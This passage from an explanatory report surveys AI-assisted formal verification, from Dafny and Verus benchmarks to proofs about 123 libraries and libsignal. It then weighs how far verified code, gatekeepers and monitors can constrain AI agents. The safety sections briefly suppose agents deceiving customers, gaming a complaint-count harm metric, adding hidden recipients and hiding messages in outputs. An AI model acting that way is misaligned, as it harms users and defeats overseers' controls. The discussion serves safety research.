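*Local Success Does Not Compose* (2025) tested models on DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of 300 automatically generated Dafny programs, each with several functions that pass data to one another. Models that did well on single functions did much worse on these programs. Their specifications were often too fragile to support the rest of the program, or their proofs did not match the code. Yan and colleagues' training study, described earlier, also found very low scores on such programs. Because the programs are artificial and the models are old, these scores show that the difficulty is real but not how large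 it is today.

### Proofs for Rust systems, December 2025

Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE*, tested models on real systems. They took 849 proof tasks from eight Rust projects that experts had verified with Verus, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. In each task, the model received one function without its proof, along with everything the function depends on. The tasks differ from those in VerusBench, an earlier set of 150 small programs:

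| Average per task | VerusBench | Real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Total lines | 32 | 947 |
| Lines of specification | 8 | 496 |
| Lines of proof | 10 | 50 |
| Loops | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Helper lemmas | 0.07 | 2.4 |

Loop invariants, the hard part of the `Largest` proof, are rare in these systems. The model instead has to understand hundreds of lines of definitions and work out which lemmas to combine. The few loops can still be very demanding, and one in Atmosphere, the operating system, needs 149 lines of invariants.

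Older models' success on small programs did not carry over to real software. Yang and colleagues recall that GPT-4o proved 90% of the tasks in VerusBench with a specialized agent system, but 20% or less of the tasks from three real projects with an extended version of that system.

By December 2025, the best combination of model and agent proved over 80% of the 849 tasks, averaging 7.2 minutes per task. It proved 83% of the 157 tasks from Atmosphere, whose code was not public until November 2025, so the models could not have memorized those proofs. Models also proved 33 Atmosphere tasks that the human experts had not yet finished.

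Stronger models needed less guidance. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model, did better in a system that gave it proof strategies and required it to plan first. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 did better as ordinary coding agents with a short prompt and access to the Verus verifier, the Verus library and a tool that detects cheating.

But people had already done the work that DafnyCOMP tests, dividing each system into functions and deciding what each one must guarantee. The task files also kept the statements of the helper lemmas that the human proofs used. VeriSoftBench's tasks, which come from real Lean projects, include similar help. Yang and colleagues also left out functions that use some of Verus' most complex features.

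An 80% success rate is also less useful for a system than for a set of exercises, because a system is fully verified only when every function passes. At that rate, about 40 functions in a project with 200 such functions would still need to be verified by people or a longer search.

### 74,000 lines of Dafny, November 2026

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, started from published descriptions of algorithms and produced complete verified programs. With Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, they verified 37 algorithms, most of them from graph theory, in more than 74,000 lines of Dafny. Their procedure has ten steps, which fall into four stages:

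1. **Agree on the target.** Claude rewrites the published algorithm as pseudocode and drafts its preconditions and postconditions. A person reviews both. A tool then locks them, together with every definition they use, because weakening a definition would weaken the specification without changing its text.
2. **Generate and test.** Tools produce a Dafny version and a Python version, and random tests check the Python version against the specification.
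3. **Test the invariants.** Claude proposes loop invariants, and a program looks for counterexamples before anyone tries to prove them.
4. **Prove.** Claude writes the lemmas and gets each claim through Dafny separately, then makes the whole file pass.

The third stage can detect invariants that are true but too weak. Suppose Claude left the third invariant out of `Largest`. On the list [5, 3], the program enters the loop with `i` equal to 1 and `m` equal to 5. The tester changes `m` to 3, which the two remaining invariants allow, and runs the loop from there. The result is 3, although the list contains a 5. No real run would reach the changed state, but the wrong result shows that the remaining invariants are too weak to prove the postcondition.

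The fourth stage shows that program size causes problems even when the mathematics is settled. A claim that Dafny can prove in isolation may time out in the full program because the solver has many other facts to consider. The main method of the Lengauer–Tarjan graph algorithm still had 36 timeouts after Claude hid some of the definitions from the solver. Hiding all of them and using lemmas to reveal only the facts each step needed removed every timeout and cut the solver's work by 93%.

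The largest program checks whether a network stays connected after any two points are removed. It has 9,731 lines and 370 lemmas, and Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked proof of this algorithm. It took 14 days, measured as elapsed time rather than hours of human work. About half of the 37 algorithms went from the first version of the pseudocode to a verified program in one calendar day, while the slowest took 123 days because work stopped until the team had better techniques.

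People mostly reviewed specifications and changed the strategy when Claude got stuck. For example, they might tell it to examine several failed claims together and look for facts missing from all of them. Sometimes they suggested an idea for a proof. Claude needed little help with one difficult algorithm, Edmonds' blossom.

This is much better than the DafnyCOMP results, but the collection contains only algorithms that the team finished, so it gives no success rate. Each program also has one clear purpose and a textbook definition of the right answer. The project did not cover memory management or other low-level details.

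### Lean proofs about code that resembles real software

Despite its title, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* studies code that is further from real software than the code in either of these studies. Its new benchmark, AEGIS, uses LeetCode problems that a single function can solve. Ganguly and colleagues excluded programs that keep state between calls, along with features their tools could not translate, such as hash tables. They attempted 2,356 problems, and for 2,045 of them they obtained a Rust program whose Lean translation gave the same outputs in every test.

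The test is realistic only in its low-level detail. Its proofs have to deal with fixed-width integers, possible indexing failures and changes to memory, which a mathematical version of the same algorithm would leave out. EasyProver's low score on this test, reported earlier, therefore comes from a harder kind of proof, not from larger programs. An agent, rather than people, wrote the 11,533 candidate specifications for the individual programs.

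### Proving that 123 libraries do not crash

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem applied proofs to existing software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

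The project turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test has an entry point, a short function that receives arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library. For a C version of `largest`, it could look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size > 0) largest(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls this function with one input after another, but even a 16-byte input has 2¹²⁸ possible values. The theorem covers all of them:

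*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Such a theorem would rule out a version of `largest` that read past the end of the data, but not one that returned the smallest element. If the test also asserted that the result is at least as large as the first element, the proof would have to establish that too. How much a theorem guarantees therefore depends partly on what the test's author thought to check.

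The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), adds that the proofs are in Rocq and that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. That is about 33 lines per instruction.

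The search for proofs also found bugs. A program that can crash cannot be proved crash-free, so a failed proof may point to a real bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. If an error could cause a crash from one of the library's entry points, the proof must apply to a corrected version.

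The guarantee has several limits:

- **Entry points.** A proof says nothing about parts of the library that the fuzz test never calls.
- **Input size.** An input of 64 MB or more could still cause a crash.
- **The machine.** The theorems describe programs running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, which could contain errors.

Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, not RISC-V. A compiler produces different machine code for each, so a proof about one version does not automatically cover the other. Many memory errors come from the source code and would affect both versions, so the RISC-V proofs are still good evidence about the library. Leip, who worked on the x86 proof described in the previous section, says x86 is notably harder to model.

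### Crash-freedom and full correctness

Crash-freedom suits this scale because the requirement is almost the same for every program. Once the team had a way to turn fuzz tests into theorems, nobody had to explain to Claude what each library was for. A proof of crash-freedom rules out many serious security flaws, but a decompressor that never crashes could still return the wrong file.

Two smaller parts of the project went further. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published standard, RFC 1950. This proof covers what the code does, but Claude was working with code that already existed.

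In the other, Claude wrote a new program, an interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust and checked with Verus. This is closer to vericoding than the work on the 123 libraries. The specification is much harder to write than "does not crash", since a full one has to state what every supported Python instruction should do. The result is encouraging, but we can't tell from one interpreter how often such a project would succeed.

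In November 2026, a Google team proved much stronger requirements for existing code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of security properties of libsignal, the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means somebody who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. The verified TLS program in F* came with no comparable proof that its keys stay secret.

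The libsignal proofs cover the unmodified library as compiled for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in most phones. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs depend on only about 26,000 lines that a user has to trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor, but reviewing them takes specialist knowledge of both cryptography and machine code.

This makes Signal the strongest example so far of success on real software. It shows that agents can prove that human-written code meets complicated requirements, if experts help state those requirements. There is less evidence that agents can design a large new system together with its specification, and much of that evidence comes from F*'s developers.

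### What people still do

In 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described an expert's experience using Claude Code with proof assistants. Claude could complete many complex proof steps alone, but needed the expert to act as its "project manager". The expert, who works for a verification company, was surprised that Claude could do even this much.

By late 2026, people spent less of their effort directing proofs and more deciding what to prove. Chaudhuri and colleagues guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents searched for proofs autonomously. Wesselink and colleagues still changed the strategy when necessary, but left the detailed proofs to Claude. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, also say that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to specifying and modelling software.

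Tolmach and Klaus give an example that needed very little human effort. Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to describe the code of Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it does not prove the code correct.

Deciding what to prove can reveal mistakes. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, began a Rocq proof about a rule for account balances before anyone had implemented the rule. The team wanted to show that accounts could always cover their fees, and within a few weeks it found an error in the design.

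Some specifications can be derived from something that already exists, so nobody has to write them. The fuzz tests are one example. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes another, a tool that reads a Rocq program and generates the theorem that a correct Lean translation must satisfy. The Rocq program defines what the translation should do, so the method works for programs of any size. Theorem argues that much software development consists of changes that likewise preserve what the existing code does. The method helps less with new features, because no earlier version defines the right behavior.

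Even when agents write all the proofs, people still have to understand what those proofs cover. Keles, a programmer who is optimistic about the technology, warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people mean many different things by "formally verified". The phrase could describe both the 123 libraries and libsignal, even though a library that passed the crash test might still give wrong answers or leak a password.

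Real software also keeps changing. A theorem about machine code applies to one compiled program, so each new release needs another proof. Agents may be able to adapt the old proof with little effort, but if the release changes what the software is supposed to do, somebody has to change the specification first.

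## How far can verified code make AI agents safe?

Proofs can make the software around an AI agent safer, and they can limit what the agent is able to do. They cannot yet show that the agent itself is honest. How much they contribute depends on what people are trying to verify:

| Target | What somebody specifies | What a checker can establish | Does the model's fluency limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
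| Software the agent delivers, such as a web server | What the program must do or never do | Every run meets the specification | Less and less for the best models, if they receive the specification |
| Programs through which the agent acts, such as a script that sends email | Which actions the script may take, and with which data | The script takes no other actions | Rarely, because most scripts are short |
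| The agent's neural network | How the network must behave, for example that it never deceives anyone | So far, simple limits on the outputs of small networks | No, because nobody knows how to state or prove the requirement |

### Software that an agent delivers

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), by a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq, sets out an optimistic plan. A model writes each program and its proof in Rocq, Lean or F*. A proof assistant then checks the proof, and a verified compiler produces the machine code. The user has to trust the specification and the proof checker, but not the model or the compiler.

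De Moura similarly says in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that anyone relying on a Lean proof needs to trust only the kernel, although a running program also depends on Lean's runtime.

The CertiRocq developer tried part of this plan in February 2026. In about four days, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line Rocq proof that one step of the compiler is correct. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. The model could imitate that earlier proof, and the developer explained the reasoning when it got stuck.

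Writing the proof is only one of the obstacles. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes several others. Some old languages, such as COBOL, have no complete mathematical definition, so nobody can prove much about programs written in them. Cost is another problem. The proof of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took 20 person-years, and limited evidence suggests that effort grows with the square of a program's length. On that basis, a program of 100,000 lines would need:

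20 × (100,000 / 10,000)² = 2,000 person-years

If AI made the work ten times faster, it would still take 200. The proofs for 123 libraries in October 2026 suggest this estimate is too pessimistic for crash-freedom, a much weaker requirement than the one proved for seL4.

Organizations may also decline to use verified software. Developers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, but few people adopted it, partly because programs written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to use it. AI could help rewrite them, but a cautious water company might still refuse to replace software that works.

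Verified software could protect power grids from AI-assisted attacks, or strengthen the sandbox that contains an agent. It would not improve the agent's decisions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

### An agent that may email only approved people

Limiting an agent's actions is a more direct way to make it safer. Suppose a company wants an agent to email only customers on an approved list. It could give the agent a small Scala library:

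```scala
trait Mailer:
  def approve(address: String): Option[Approved]
  def send(to: Approved, body: String): Unit
```

The library defines `Approved` so that no other code can create a value of that type. The `approve` method looks up an address and returns an `Approved` value only if the address is on the list. The compiler accepts the first of these lines and rejects the second:

```scala
mailer.approve("ada@example.com").foreach(to => mailer.send(to, text))
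mailer.send("eve@example.com", text)
```

The second line fails because it passes a string where `send` requires an `Approved` value. If Ada's address were not on the list, the first line would compile but send nothing. A system such as TACIT can also deny the script any other network access, so the script cannot bypass the library.

The types guarantee that the script goes through `approve`, but not that `approve` reads the list correctly. A proof about the library could establish that, using this specification:

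*Every recipient of every message that the library sends is on the approved list.*

If the specification mentioned only the "To" field, a library that let the agent add hidden recipients in the "Bcc" field would pass verification. The agent also must not be able to edit the list of approved addresses. Even then, an approved address might belong to a mailing list that forwards every message to hundreds of people.

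Even a perfect version of this rule is only a small part of "do no harm by email":

| Requirement | Can a type or proof enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Email only approved addresses | Yes, if every message goes through the library |
| Send at most 20 messages a day | Yes, with a verified counter in the library |
| Ask a person before sending | Yes, but the person may approve a message without reading it |
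| Never reveal a confidential file | Partly. Types can keep the file's contents out of the message, but not the same facts learned elsewhere |
| State only true facts | Only for facts that a program can look up, such as a delivery date |
| Never deceive or pressure the reader | No, because this depends on how the reader understands the message |
| Cause no damage when the reader acts on the message | No, because this depends on what people do later |

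The company could make the agent safer still by restricting what it writes. If the agent can only choose one of eight fixed messages, such as "Your order has shipped", its choice carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. That leaves little room for manipulation, but the agent could still tell a customer that an order has shipped when it has not, and it could no longer answer unexpected questions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) proposes limits of this kind to stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers.

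### From permitted actions to safe outcomes

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, distinguish a requirement on a system's outputs from a requirement on what happens in the world as a result. "Email only approved addresses" is about outputs. "Cause no damage" is about outcomes, so proving it requires a mathematical description of the world. Their framework has three parts:

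- The **world model** predicts what would happen if the AI's output took effect.
- The **safety specification** states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The **verifier** proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

For an AI that manages a power grid, the world model might predict how the voltage responds to each proposed change, and the specification might set a safe voltage range. The system would carry out only changes that the verifier accepts. Because the verifier checks the proposals themselves, nobody would need to understand how the AI produced them.

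The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% for an error rate of 0.1% and about 90% for an error rate of 0.01%.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove something false, so people could safely let it write both code and proofs as long as it does not write the checker. They also want hardware, including the chips that run AI models, to run only code that comes with a proof of safety.

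Some researchers argue that systems without proofs of safety are dangerous. A computer has a finite number of states, so if it can never break a certain rule, a proof of this exists in principle. If no proof exists, the rule can be broken, and a powerful AI may find out how. This reasoning applies to a mathematical description of the computer, not to the physical machine, and the proof could be too long for anyone to find.

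Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving it correct. In 2023, they called the last two "the two really hard steps". Models have since become much better at both, so the specification is now often the harder part.

### The critics and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this showed only that the software was free of certain internal faults, not that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of Mars mission failure to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

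Dickson applies the same argument to machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro had imagined AI systems that would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans. Dickson replies that predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

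Ammann, who now directs a government research programme on this approach, replies that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as it does not rule out anything that could really happen. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but such mistakes are acceptable in a cautious rule.

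Omohundro gives a simpler answer in the comments on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. This applies the email library's rule to DNA. It is practical because the proof only has to show that the machine makes nothing outside the list. People still have to decide which sequences are safe, so the proposal is much more modest than the 2023 paper's.

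Harms such as deception are difficult to specify in any form. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute can fail when an AI optimizes for it. If the company measured harm by the number of complaints, the agent could score well by misleading only people who never complain.

Ammann proposes setting limits for each use, such as a range of safe voltages, rather than defining harm in general. AI systems could help by looking for bad outcomes that a draft specification permits. She considers the approach promising for power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. By that standard, the approach can't cover the text of an ordinary email either.

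The replies about uncertainty are stronger. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds, responding to Ammann in the comments, likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks whether it still is.

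His other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that advocates use simple, well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. He also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The 2026 proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries partly meet this challenge by showing that agents can verify real software. They do not include a model of human behavior or the physical environment, so his main doubt remains unresolved.

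Dickson also predicted that AI would help more with proofs than with modelling the world and writing specifications. The evidence from 2026 fits that prediction so far, although language models have also improved at writing specifications.

### The agent's own neural network

A proof about the network itself would be the most valuable, because it could cover everything the agent does. Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof is completely intractable, since even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Ammann largely agrees, and says guaranteed safe AI does not try to prove anything about large models.

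Researchers can prove limits on the outputs of much smaller networks. One method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose the input x is between 0 and 1, and a tiny network calculates:

a = x, b = x, output = a − b

The output is always 0. But a method that tracks only the ranges of a and b, which are each between 0 and 1, gives an output range of −1 to 1. In a large network, such errors can build up until the range is useless. More precise methods also track how the values are related, but they need more computation. Omohundro thinks methods of this kind are unlikely to be practical for the networks behind current language models.

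Even an exact range for the numbers a network outputs would not show that the model is honest, because nobody has a formula that separates deceptive answers from honest ones.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose to avoid the problem by replacing the neural network with ordinary code. They argue that neural networks are especially good at learning, but that code could run what they have learned just as efficiently. An AI could write down its own knowledge as code, or researchers could extract it with tools that analyse the network's internal workings. Another AI would then prove the code safe. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need human-level intelligence to write down all its knowledge, by which point some researchers would consider it too late. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code could match machine learning at the tasks it does best.

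Skill at writing Lean or Dafny would help only after somebody had extracted the code and decided what to prove about it. A model that writes flawless proofs could still deceive its users in conversation.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann has since taken over. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work, such as managing physical infrastructure, with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

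The programme has since changed in three ways:

- **No specialized models.** In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why the programme had stopped selecting a team to train AI for its tools. He expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went towards the tools themselves.
- **Cybersecurity first.** ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems. In 2026 it invited teams to build and attack verified software instead, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.
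- **Less emphasis on gatekeepers.** The new plan of May 2026, set out by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

ARIA attributes the changes mainly to the speed of AI progress, not to its critics. But the programme has moved from verifying physical systems towards verifying software, which critics considered feasible. It still plans to return to physical systems as the tools improve. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the new plan.

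### Does scarce training data block these routes?

One pessimistic argument says that verified code cannot make AI agents safe because models have seen too little of it:

1. The public has access to very little code in verified or effect-typed languages.
2. Models therefore write these languages unreliably.
3. If models write them unreliably, people cannot rely on the results for safety.

Public code is indeed scarce, but AI companies may have generated much more of their own.

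The claim that scarcity makes models unreliable described models well in 2024, but it no longer fits the best models when they receive a clear specification. ARIA bet on this change when it stopped funding specialized models, and the results of 2026 have largely supported that bet. The claim still holds for many small open models, which matters to anyone who, like the CertiRocq developer, does not want to depend on a few companies for proofs.

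The last step of the argument is the weakest. Because the checker rejects code that violates its specification, an unreliable model makes the accepted code less safe only if the specification is wrong. More Dafny code in the training data might improve the specifications a model writes in general, but it would not show which customers a company wants to email, or that the company forgot about the "Bcc" field.

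The argument is strongest for delivered software. These programs can be long, they may need languages or libraries that a model hardly knows, and a single missing proof leaves the system only partly verified. Scarce training data can still make these projects slow or expensive, particularly with smaller models.

This argument is much weaker for the short scripts an agent uses to act, although unfamiliarity may still cause problems when a script has to fit into a larger program, as in LACUNA.

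The argument barely applies to the agent's neural network. Even many more verified programs would not provide a definition of deception or a way to prove that a network with billions of parameters never deceives.
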